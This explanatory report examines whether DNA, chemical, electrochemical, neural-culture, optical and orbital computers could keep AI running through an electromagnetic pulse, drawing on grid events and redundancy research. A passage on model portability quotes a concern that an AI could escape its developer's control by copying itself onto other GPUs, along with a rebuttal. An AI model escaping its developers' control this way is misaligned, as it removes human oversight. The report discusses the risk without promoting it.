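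An attacker would have easier ways to ruin a DNA network. Huang and Noh warn that nucleases, common enzymes that digest DNA, can threaten the network's memory. Xiong and colleagues' switches stop working in an alkaline solution of pH 9. Stray DNA strands from another experiment could also give a false result.

### The electronics around the tube

The reactions themselves need no electricity, but almost everything else in the laboratory does.

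| Task | Usual equipment | Possible substitute after a pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Designing strands and calculating weights | Computer | Existing designs, or a network that learns its weights |
| Making the strands | Automated DNA synthesiser | Dried strands made in advance |
| Purifying the assembled molecules | Gel with an electric current through it | Molecules purified in advance |
| Measuring and mixing | Liquid-handling robot | Hand-held mechanical pipette |
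| Heating and slow cooling | Programmable heater | Hot water that cools gradually |
| Reading the answer | Lamp, light detector and computer | Possibly a lamp, a colour filter and the human eye |

The substitutes could plausibly work for one tube, but not for 67 million. Someone would have to add the inputs by hand and judge several faint colours by eye, and the DNA strands would run out without a factory to make more.

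The timing of a pulse matters less for a DNA network than for an electronic or optical computer. If a pulse disabled the fluorescence reader halfway through a 24-hour calculation, the strands would keep reacting. The answer would remain in the tube as a concentration of glowing molecules, which the operator could measure after restarting or replacing the reader. A pulse that disrupted the heater could do more damage, because the wrong temperature would change the reactions.

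### Storing a model's weights in DNA

DNA could also store a copy of an AI model without doing any computing. DNA storage encodes data in the order of the bases, not in the concentrations of different strands. There are four possible bases, so each can represent two bits, with A for 00, C for 01, and so on. The yardstick model's 128 billion bits would fit in 64 billion bases.

DNA is easiest to make in short pieces, so the file would have to be split up. Suppose each strand has 150 bases, with 100 for data and the rest for an address and error correction. The file would then need 640 million different strands, or 96 billion bases. With a thousand copies of each strand, the DNA would weigh about 50 nanograms, roughly a thousandth as much as a grain of salt.

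At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per base, writing the file would cost about $10 million. If the price were a hundred times lower, it would still cost $100,000, while a memory card of the same capacity costs a few dollars.

Reading is cheaper but slow. One type of machine pulls DNA through tiny pores at about 400 bases a second per pore. With 2,000 pores, reading every base ten times to catch errors would take two weeks. Large laboratory sequencers would be faster, since they can read trillions of bases in a run of about two days. A computer would then have to put the pieces in order and correct the mistakes.

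Dry DNA in a sealed tube should survive an E1 pulse at least as well as DNA in solution, and it can last for centuries if kept cold, dry and away from ultraviolet light. Pulse resistance alone is a poor reason to store a model's weights in DNA, because an optical disc or one of the SD memory cards that survived Przesmycki and Wnuk's tests would work as well. A computer could also load the weights from either in minutes. DNA makes more sense for archives that must last for centuries or fit into a very small space. The model could run again only if a sequencer and a computer also survived, and a shielded cabinet that protected them could hold an ordinary copy of the weights.

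## Electrochemical devices, reacting chemicals and living neurons

Besides networks of specially designed DNA molecules, "electrochemical" and "chemical" computing can refer to memory chips that store numbers by moving ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules), reactors full of ordinary chemicals, or living neurons on electrodes. A pulse would affect the working parts of these three systems very differently, but all three currently need electronics.

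### Memory cells that move ions

An electrochemical memory cell is built like a tiny rechargeable battery. Its gate stores ions such as hydrogen or lithium. Its channel, often made of tungsten oxide, has an electrical conductance that depends on how many ions it contains. An electrolyte between the gate and the channel lets ions through but blocks electrons.

To write a weight, the control circuit applies a short voltage pulse to the gate. This pushes some ions through the electrolyte into the channel, and electrons flow in through the wiring to balance their charge. The extra electrons make the channel conduct better. If each pulse added 1 microsiemens (µS), a unit of conductance, ten pulses would raise the channel from 10 to 20 µS. The circuit then disconnects the gate, so the electrons cannot flow back and most of the ions stay in the channel.

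To read the weight, the circuit applies a small voltage across the channel and measures the current, which equals the voltage times the conductance. In the earlier example, inputs 3 and 4 with weights 2 and −1 gave 2. Here 0.3 and 0.4 volts can represent the inputs, and conductances of 20 and 10 µS can represent the sizes of the weights. The first cell passes 6 microamperes, and the second passes 4 onto a separate wire for negative weights. Subtracting the second current from the first leaves 2 microamperes, which represents the answer. Currents from cells on the same wire add automatically, so a grid of cells can calculate a whole layer's sums at once.

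An organic electrochemical transistor works similarly, but its channel is a conducting plastic that absorbs ions from salty water or a gel. In the most common plastic, positive ions lower the conductance. The ions drift back out when the gate voltage is removed, unless the circuit disconnects the gate. These transistors work at less than a volt and suit sensors on the skin or in the body, but they are slow compared with silicon transistors.

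In 2024 a team at POSTECH, a South Korean university, described a grid of 64 × 64 electrochemical memory cells, apparently the largest at the time. Each grid could hold 4,096 weights, so the yardstick model would need about two million of them, or four million if negative weights needed separate cells.

The grid has metal wires along its rows and columns, and ordinary electronics supply the voltages and measure the currents, so it could pick up a surge like any other chip. A surge might also change the weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2022 that they could write to a cell of this type with five-nanosecond pulses of up to about ten volts. The standard E1 pulse is several times longer and could induce hundreds of volts in a centimetre of unprotected wire. A restart would not restore the old weights, so the operator would have to reload them from a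 copy. Slower cells might be safer because their ions would hardly have time to move during the pulse.

### A reactor that makes sugars

In the formose reaction, formaldehyde and related small molecules combine into a changing mixture of sugars and other compounds. Baltussen, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Chemical reservoir computation in a self-organizing reaction network*, used this mixture as a computer without designing any of the reactions. Pumps feed four chemicals into a stirred chamber of less than half a millilitre. The amounts of these chemicals are the input, and the composition of the mixture that flows out depends on them in complicated ways.

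This approach is called reservoir computing, and the reacting mixture is the reservoir. Training changes only the readout, where a computer multiplies each measured signal by a weight and adds the results. The computer adjusts the weights until the sum is close to the desired answer.

A simple example is the XOR task, in which the answer should be 1 if exactly one of two input chemicals, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of A and B can do this, because if each alone gives 1, both together give 2. But if A and B react to form a product, P, the readout can subtract twice the amount of P, giving 0 when both are present.

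| A | B | P | A + B − 2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The real reactor offers many more signals, and a mass spectrometer, which sorts ions by mass, tracks 106 of them. Baltussen and colleagues tested 132 combinations of formaldehyde and sodium hydroxide, then trained separate readouts on the same data for XOR and other tasks, such as deciding whether a combination fell inside a circle. The reactor did about as well as standard machine-learning programs on most of the harder tasks, but the circle was a clear exception, and the only one. Each combination took 30 minutes, so running all 132 took at least 66 hours.

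The reactor can also follow changes over time. The team varied one input every minute and trained readouts to match a computer model of 87 substances and 92 reactions in the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. After half an hour of training, most predictions stayed close to the model for the next hour, but they were poor for substances that build up or break down very slowly. In another test, three inputs varied chaotically and the readout forecast them two minutes ahead. Its forecasts were accurate for several hours for two of the inputs, but less accurate for the third, formaldehyde.

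This works because the mixture holds traces of earlier inputs. Baltussen and colleagues call this "fading memory" because the flow gradually washes the traces out. Molecules spend an average of two minutes in the chamber, so less than 1% of the original liquid remains after ten minutes. The memory lasts long enough to forecast a changing signal, but not to hold a conversation with a language model.

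Baltussen told Radboud University that chemical computers won't replace digital ones but might handle specialised tasks in data centres. The group has since switched to enzymes, in *A recursive enzymatic competition network capable of multitask molecular information processing*.

### Red and blue cells in Glasgow

Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow uses the Belousov–Zhabotinsky (BZ) reaction, in which a mixture of acids, bromate and an iron compound alternates between red and blue. *A programmable chemical computer with memory and pattern recognition* (Parrilla-Gutierrez, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes a tray divided into 25 connected cells, each with a magnetic stirrer. Stirring a cell makes it oscillate, and the liquid carries the effect to its neighbours. The input is the pattern of stirrers that are switched on.

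The team used 20 patterns, some of them shaped like digits or letters. A webcam filmed the colours, a program labelled each cell red or blue, and a neural network on an ordinary computer classified the pattern. The network was right 80.5% of the time and a deeper network 92.5%, compared with 5% for guessing.

These figures may be too high. The data consisted of 2,236 short excerpts from 60 recordings, three of each pattern, and neighbouring excerpts overlapped. Unless the team put all the excerpts from each recording in either the training set or the test set, some test excerpts were nearly identical to training excerpts. When the team replaced the BZ mixture with pure water, the network could not classify the patterns. But pure water doesn't turn red or blue, so there was little for the camera to detect.

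Parrilla-Gutierrez and colleagues claim that the tray performs the equivalent of a million operations a second. They estimated that an electronic imitation of one minute of the chemistry would need 60 million logic gates, and divided by 60. The imitation was a neural network with 33,500 weights, so counting multiplications and additions instead gives about 67,000 operations for that minute, or 1,100 a second. At that rate, the tray would take more than five months to produce one token of the yardstick model's output, and there is no way to load the model's weights into the chemicals.

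*A programmable hybrid digital chemical information processor based on the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's later machine, which has up to 49 cells and extra stirrers between them. It solved small puzzles such as dividing 1, 3, 4 and 8 into two groups with equal sums (1 + 3 + 4 = 8). The computer proposes a division and sets the stirrers to match. The cells' colours, which are partly unpredictable, then help determine whether the computer keeps that division.

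A little randomness can help here because a method that accepts only improvements may get stuck. For a puzzle with eight numbers, Sharma and colleagues calculated that the hybrid method could find a solution from any of the 256 starting arrangements, while a deterministic method failed from many of them. However, an ordinary computer could check all 256 in far less than a second, and it can also generate random numbers.

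| Job | Formose reactor | BZ machines |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the input | Syringe pumps set the flow of chemicals | Motors set the stirring speeds |
| Responding to it | Reactions among sugars | Colour changes that spread between cells |
| Measuring the response | Mass spectrometer | Camera |
| Working out the answer | Computer adds up weighted signals | Computer runs a neural network or other program |

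Both groups want the chemistry to do more of the processing. Baltussen and colleagues mixed the reactor's output with reagents that turn different colours, so that the colour shows something about the input, but they still heated and photographed the samples. Sharma and colleagues suggest replacing the camera with a dense array of electronic sensors, which would make the machine more efficient but add more parts that a pulse could damage.

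The liquids should withstand an E1 pulse for the same reasons as a DNA solution, but the pumps, motors and instruments might not. If the BZ stirrers stopped, the oscillations could continue for up to eight cycles, or about five to eight minutes. Even with stirring, the chemicals eventually run out, and in the 2020 experiments the team used only 30 minutes of each run.

### How ions carry a nerve signal

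*Applications of Information Theory Methods for Evolutionary Optimization of Chemical Computers* points out that the brain is also a chemical computer and can carry out many tasks faster than a powerful electronic one. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. Intelligence therefore does not require electronic chips, but the brain still uses electricity, carried by ions in salty water instead of electrons in metal.

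A neuron's membrane is an insulating layer about 5 nanometres thick. Molecular pumps in it keep sodium ions outside and potassium ions inside, which leaves the inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. If signals from other neurons reduce this difference to about 55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in. The inside becomes positive for about a millisecond, until other channels let potassium ions out. This voltage change opens the next channels along the fibre, so the signal travels without weakening. At the far end, it usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

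Neurons can learn because the strength of these connections changes with use, somewhat as training changes the weights in an artificial network.

### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected mouse or human neurons to the video game *Pong*. The researchers grew the cells on chips covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, gives the number of cells as about a million per chip. Several of the team worked for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that now sells computers based on the idea.

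Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the location and rate of their pulses indicated where the ball was. The computer moved the paddle up or down according to which of two other areas of the culture was more active. All the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular signal after a hit, but the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses after a miss. The team expected the neurons to change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

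In 399 sessions, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Only neurons that received the game's signals improved. The controls were a dish of plain liquid, random noise moving the paddle, and neurons that received no information about the ball. The human neurons started significantly worse than the plain liquid, which accounts for part of their improvement, but they finished better than all the controls.

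In a second experiment, cultures improved when they received regular pulses after hits and random ones after misses. They did not improve significantly when a miss led only to silence, or when the ball bounced back. This is good evidence that the feedback changed how the neurons behaved. However, the cultures did no better on the third day than on the first, so there is little sign that they kept what they had learned.

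Critics have objected more to the wording than to the data. Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker meaning than the usual one, the capacity to feel. Other neuroscientists replied in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent.

### The CL1 and *Doom*

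Cortical Labs' commercial machine, the CL1, contains living human neurons on a silicon chip and the equipment that keeps them alive. In March 2026 the company opened a small data centre in Melbourne with 120 CL1s. Each machine has about 200,000 cells according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, though Notebookcheck's *CL1 wetware computer plays Doom* gives 800,000. A rack of 20 followed in August in Singapore, where the company had talked of about 1,000.

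Each machine uses 25 to 30 watts. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons* notes that the partners in Singapore gave no benchmark, so how much useful work the machines do with this power is unknown. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips.

In the company's best-known demonstration, neurons play the shooting game *Doom*. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote software that turns the scene into electrical pulses, counts the neurons' responses and converts the counts into moves. Information Age quotes Brett Kagan, the company's chief science officer, as saying the cells play "like a beginner who's never seen a computer".

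It is unclear how much the neurons contribute. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system did better than its learning algorithm alone, which suggests the cells helped. But Research & Development World points out that the learning algorithm, the image processing and the rewards all run on ordinary silicon. Cole had to work to stop the software that translates the cells' signals from beating the game by itself. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* argues that the software might have played better without any cells.

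Replacing the neurons' signals with zeros or random numbers would show how much worse the system plays without them. Research & Development World describes a trial without living cells, in which results varied greatly with the random starting conditions. That trial could not show whether living neurons learn, which would require repeated tests with a live culture and the same controls.

### What a short pulse does to a cell

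A neuron has something that a DNA solution lacks, a very thin insulating layer that a voltage can puncture. For a round cell in a steady field, the highest voltage that the field adds across the membrane is roughly:

V ≈ 1.5 × E × r

Here r is the cell's radius. If a field of 50,000 volts per metre reached a cell with a radius of 10 micrometres, the result would be 0.75 volts. Membranes generally begin to leak at between half a volt and one volt, so a long pulse of that strength could harm the cell.

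E1 is much too short for this, because the membrane takes around a quarter of a microsecond to charge, about ten times the width of the standard pulse. Salty water also conducts, so the field around the cells is much weaker than in the air.

Laboratory measurements support this. Andrei Pakhomov's group at Old Dominion University in Virginia has applied electric pulses directly to the liquid around nerve cells. The membranes of neurons from the hippocampus, a part of the brain, began to leak when 200-nanosecond pulses reached 150,000 to 190,000 volts per metre. Some of the neurons fired, typically at about 300,000 volts per metre. With 12-nanosecond pulses, the group needed 330,000 to 880,000 volts per metre to make a nerve fire, and tens of thousands of these pulses did no lasting damage.

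The standard E1 pulse peaks at a third of the lowest of these figures, even before the water weakens it, so a single pulse should neither damage neurons nor make them fire. The margin against IEMI is less certain, because long neurons respond differently from round ones and rapidly repeated pulses can have an effect at lower fields. Microwaves could also overheat the neurons, which are kept at 37°C. A steady beam strong enough to warm a DNA solution noticeably might begin to harm them after little more than a minute.

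The electrodes are a much greater weakness. DishBrain used signals of 150 millivolts, and an E1 surge in unshielded wiring could be thousands of times as large. The surge would probably destroy the chip's amplifiers and might kill the cells that touch the electrodes. Even if the neurons survived, they would need warmth, fresh liquid and the right mixture of gases. The CL1 provides these with electric pumps and controllers, and if this equipment failed, the culture would probably die within hours or days.

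### Speed, size, lifetime and copying

| | Ion-based memory | Reacting chemicals | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nanoseconds to milliseconds for a write | 40–60 seconds for a BZ cycle, 30 minutes for a formose classification | About a millisecond for a signal, minutes to learn |
| Size | 4,096 cells in a large grid | 106 measured signals, or up to 49 BZ cells | Hundreds of thousands of cells |
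| Lifetime | Many millions of writes in good devices, though stored values drift | About an hour for a BZ mixture, longer for formose if the pumps keep running | Usually about six months |
| Copying a trained state | Possible, with some error | Easy for the readout, uncertain for the chemistry | No known method |

The BZ reaction can run faster than it does in the Glasgow machine. *Complex chemical reaction networks for future information processing* gives a range of 1 to 100 cycles a second, which is at least 40 times the machine's speed but still millions of times slower than a processor. The lifetime of neurons also varies. Cortical Labs says it has kept some alive for 500 days, though it has to replace the tubing every five or six months.

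Ion-based memory is the only one of these technologies that could plausibly hold the yardstick model, because engineers can set each weight separately. It is also the most similar to an ordinary chip, and would probably be about as vulnerable to a pulse.

The trained part of a chemical reservoir is a short list of readout weights in a computer file, which anyone can copy exactly. The copy is useful with a second reactor only if that reactor responds like the first. Even with a single reactor, Baltussen and colleagues had to correct their measurements for day-to-day drift in the spectrometer.

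An operator can't back up a neural culture, because what it has learned lies in a huge number of connections, and no instrument can read them all or reproduce them in another dish. The cells also settle on the electrodes in a different arrangement each time. An operator who lost a culture would have to grow and train another. In the DishBrain work, human neurons grown by one method took 73 days to begin firing in synchronised bursts, and a faster method still took two to three weeks.

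## Whether different hardware would remove the shared weakness

All AI runs on electronics, which an electromagnetic pulse can disable. If some AI ran on a different substrate, a single attack could no longer stop all of it. The difficulty of replacing lost hardware complicates this argument for non-electronic AI, because an operator who loses a neural culture has to grow and train another, while one who loses a graphics card can copy the model onto a new one.

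Almost all AI runs on electronics, and so far the alternatives depend on electronics too. Lightmatter's and Microsoft's optical processors, the DNA networks and the neural cultures all needed electronic equipment, and none comes close to running the yardstick model. A pulse does not disable computers that are out of its range or behind a good enough shield. AI services can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a pulse.

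### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose an operator runs the same AI service at three sites, and each site has a probability of 0.1 of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three sites fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that a fifth of each site's failures come from a cause that stops all three sites at once. That shared cause has a probability of 0.02, and each site fails on its own with a probability of 0.08. The probability that all three fail becomes:

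0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about 20 times as high as before. More sites would hardly help, because even with ten the result would still be about 0.02.

Different hardware helps only to the extent that it removes shared causes of failure. Suppose pulses account for half of the shared risk, and blackouts and faulty software for the rest. If one site switched to hardware that no pulse could affect, the probability of losing all three sites would fall to about 0.011. Most of the remaining risk would come from blackouts and faulty software. If the new hardware were less reliable and broke down on its own with a probability of 0.3, the probability of losing all three would be about 0.015.

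These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a pulse attack is. But they show that the case for a second substrate depends on how the risk from pulses compares with other shared risks.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Designers can easily overlook shared causes of failure. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

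Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed millions of tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

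Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is 0°. Programmers at both universities made these shared mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

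The results also contain good evidence for diversity. In 92% of the tests where any program failed (about 15,200 tests), only one of the 27 programs did, so a majority vote would have given the right answer. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

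Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms were inaccurate. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, later supported their main point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. The question is becoming practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

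Designers of different kinds of hardware could still choose the same parts. A company that builds an optical computer will probably buy standard power supplies, network switches and cooling controllers, because designing new ones would be expensive. Its computer would then have the same weak points as the GPU servers it was meant to back up.

### Software monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating system and were therefore vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. It argued that the only remedy was to avoid such a monoculture. A follow-up article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003), compared computing to farming, where a monoculture needs ever more energy, fertiliser and other inputs.

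Later events have supported the warning. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (Gulf News, *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*). The affected organisations all ran the same software, even though they had separate buildings, staff and power supplies.

Using different hardware helps only if the systems don't share the weakness that an attack exploits. A worm written for Nvidia's software might not affect Google's chips, but an electromagnetic pulse could damage both.

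Varying a single product can provide diversity. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista, making copies differ enough that an attack on one might fail on another. An AI operator could do something similar by keeping some ordinary computers behind steel and others unplugged in storage. The two groups would respond differently to a pulse but could run the same model.

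Someone also has to maintain a second kind of hardware, update its software and learn how to repair it. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable, because it adds components that can fail.

### Moving a model to another chip

A digital model is easy to move because its weights are numbers in a file. A network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could transfer the yardstick model's 16 GB in about 13 seconds. Engineers can run the model on an Nvidia GPU, on one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or, more slowly, on an ordinary processor. They may have to adapt the software, and small differences in rounding may occasionally change a word in the output, but they don't have to retrain the model.

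A model that can run on both GPUs and TPUs doesn't depend on any one chip, but it still depends on electronics. Both are silicon chips on circuit boards, with similar memory and power converters. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures advanced AI chips for both Nvidia and Google, so chips from different brands may even come from the same factory.

Portability also raises concerns about losing control of AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Gulf News that an AI might escape its developer's control by running on "some other GPU". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied that the best current models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

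The two views apply to models of different sizes. The yardstick model fits on one good graphics card, so it could run on a very large number of machines. A model 100 times as large would need 1,600 GB for its weights alone, which would fill 20 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and those chips would need fast connections between them.

### Knowledge that dies with the device

Analog hardware is harder to copy because no two devices are exactly alike. Suppose a cell in an analog chip multiplies 10% too strongly. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the answer should be 2, but the chip calculates:

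3 × 2.2 − 4 × 1 = 2.6

Training the network on that chip can correct the error by lowering the cell's setting from 2 to about 1.82. But if someone copies the new settings to a chip whose cells are accurate, the result is:

3 × 1.82 − 4 × 1 = 1.46

The copied settings are correct only on the original chip. A real network has thousands or billions of such differences.

AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him explaining that the learned values are useful only for one particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". An ordinary digital model is "immortal" because its weights work on another computer. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) likewise describes the knowledge in a mortal system's weights as disappearing when the hardware fails.

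According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), analog hardware becomes efficient by using its own physics to do a calculation instead of imitating it digitally. Learning methods can work around manufacturing differences between devices, but the network then becomes specialised for one device. Engineers might accept this limitation to save energy.

Mortality is partly a matter of degree. An operator can keep the intended weights in a digital file, measure each analog chip's errors and adjust its settings to compensate. The operator can also train a second chip to imitate the first one's answers, but only while the first still works. Neither method could recover what a neural culture had learned after the culture had died.

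The need for calibration or retraining is a serious drawback in a backup. After an attack, the operator of a digital system could load the weights into any suitable computer that still worked. The operator of an analog system would also need measuring instruments, time and perhaps the original training data. People worried about rogue AI might see this difficulty as an advantage, since a model that works on only one device can't easily spread.

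### Data centres that leave the grid together

An optical data centre would still need electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market, a single grid fault recently affected many sites at once, without any electromagnetic pulse.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt transmission line out of service. Data centres using about 3,800 MW, enough for a dozen 300 MW AI campuses, then switched to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by the regional grid operator, PJM. It was the largest such event PJM had experienced. Utility Dive reports that PJM's total load fell by 3.8%.

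The data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves. A Dominion Energy official told PJM that the first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand and raised the grid's voltage. *Large Load Risk* (Henry), an article from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives a total of only about 3,000 MW, which may cover just the first wave. Henry also says that the grid's frequency jumped across the whole Eastern Interconnection, which serves most of eastern North America.

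A similar event in July 2024 shows why separate sites can respond in the same way. A lightning protection device failed on another 230,000-volt line, causing a series of disturbances lasting only milliseconds, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The owners later confirmed that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power, as described in *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid.

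Many of these data centres had equipment that counted voltage disturbances. It typically switched the site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected the site by hand. Power Magazine reports that about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third disturbance and did not return for hours. Different processors would not have prevented this, because equipment in the power supply triggered the switch.

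In these events, the data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, so many users may have noticed nothing. A HEMP would be harder to withstand because E3 could distort the voltage across a much larger region. Many more sites might then switch to backup power at once, just after E1 had exposed their generators' controls to a surge.

NERC has begun to treat these sudden losses as a serious threat to the grid. Planning studies had not predicted them, according to NERC's April draft alert (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the losses happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

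In May, NERC issued the final alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven actions for grid companies. These include collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites before they start operating, and working with owners so that data centres stay connected through brief faults. The actions are not mandatory, but Henry expects NERC to file its first binding standards for data centres by the end of 2026. Better settings would prevent some unnecessary switching, but they could not supply power during a real blackout.

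### Parts, factories and staff

A different processor would still need cooling and repairs. On Earth, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, which is fairly simple and cheap (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). After a widespread attack, the technicians would need transport, working telephones and spare parts, and many operators might want the same parts at once.

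A factory on another continent might escape the pulse, but making an advanced chip takes months. If E3 damaged large power transformers, replacing them could take even longer. An operator might therefore have working processors of any kind but no way to power them.

Unusual hardware could make these problems worse. The owner of a broken GPU server could look for spare parts in other data centres, in shops or even in gaming computers. An optical processor might have only one manufacturer, and few engineers might know how to repair it.

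### Many sites and stored copies

Dispersal means putting the same hardware in different places. If the sites are far enough apart, it can protect against a shared cause of failure without a new kind of computer. The table compares dispersal with two other precautions.

| Precaution | Local microwave attack | High-altitude pulse | Regional blackout | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second site in a nearby city | Good protection | Little | Little | Little, if the sites share software |
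| Second site on another continent | Good protection | Good against a single explosion | Good protection | Little, if the sites share software |
| Spare computer and weights in a shielded cabinet | Good protection | Good protection | Good with a generator | Good if disconnected and uninfected |
| Optical processor in the same building | Little while its supporting electronics are exposed | Little while its supporting electronics are exposed | None | Little, if it runs the same software |

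How far apart the sites must be depends on the height of the explosion, because E1 reaches only places with a line of sight to it. For an explosion at height h, the distance along the ground to the horizon is:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. At 400 km, the height of Starfish Prime, the distance is about 2,200 km, so two sites more than 4,400 km apart could not both be in view of the same explosion. An explosion at that height could be in view of data centres in both Virginia and Oregon, which are about 3,600 km apart, but not in both Virginia and Dublin, which are about 5,500 km apart.

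The field would be much weaker near the horizon, and Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces the strongest fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Sites much closer than 4,400 km might therefore escape serious damage, but an attacker with several weapons could reach both continents. Users would also need a working connection to the distant site, and undersea cables contain electrically powered amplifiers.

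Offline copies are cheaper than a second data centre. Someone could keep the yardstick model's weights on a memory card in a metal box, along with a computer that can run them, left unplugged, which would also help protect it. The model might be slightly out of date, and users would have to wait while someone set it up.

### AI computers in orbit

Putting computers in orbit is the most extreme form of dispersal. In Project Suncatcher, Google is studying solar-powered satellites that carry TPUs and communicate by laser. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a possible cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre, orbiting about 650 km above the Earth. These computers would not depend on the grid or on diesel deliveries, but they would still be electronic.

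AI has so far run in orbit only on a small scale. *Space-CIM* (2026) mentions an Nvidia H100 that has run jobs in orbit, such as training nanoGPT, a small language model.

Google's team tested a TPU and its host computer with a beam of protons to see how natural radiation in space would affect them. The team measured the dose in rads, a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in a material. It expected the hardware to receive about 150 rad a year behind a shield equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 over a five-year mission. The TPU's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, but the radiation dose caused no permanent failure even at 15,000.

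The chip produced an undetected error about once every 17 rad, or roughly nine times a year at the expected dose. At one answer a second, that is about one error in three million answers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable for a model in use but say the effect on training needs more study.

Radiation can corrupt more than the weights. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists drivers, stored data and scheduling software as parts at risk. It recommends several layers of protection, such as using error-correcting memory, duplicating calculations and saving progress regularly.

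A nuclear explosion could greatly increase the radiation in orbit. Satellites would escape the worst of E1, which travels mainly towards the ground, but the explosion also releases electrons that the Earth's magnetic field can trap for months or years. Starfish Prime added about 10²⁹ of them, according to *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015). Seven satellites failed within months, mainly because the radiation damaged their solar cells. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, received an estimated 100 times the expected dose.

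If Google's chips also received 100 times their expected dose, they would reach 2,000 rad in about seven weeks and 15,000 rad in a year. This comparison is rough because Telstar flew in a different orbit and a 10 mm aluminium shield would stop most of the trapped electrons. The chips might therefore last much longer, but the shield would not protect the solar panels outside it.

Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, studied 21 hypothetical explosions for a US commission on EMP. They concluded that satellites in low orbits would be at serious risk if designed only for natural radiation, while satellites in much higher orbits, such as those used for GPS, would be in danger only from the largest explosions. They estimated that their predictions could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

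The same explosion can therefore cause computers on the ground to fail through its pulse and computers in orbit to fail through trapped electrons. They would probably fail at different times, since a satellite might keep working for weeks after a pulse had disabled a data centre. But a satellite's damaged parts would be hard to replace, and Google's team suggests launching spare capacity instead.

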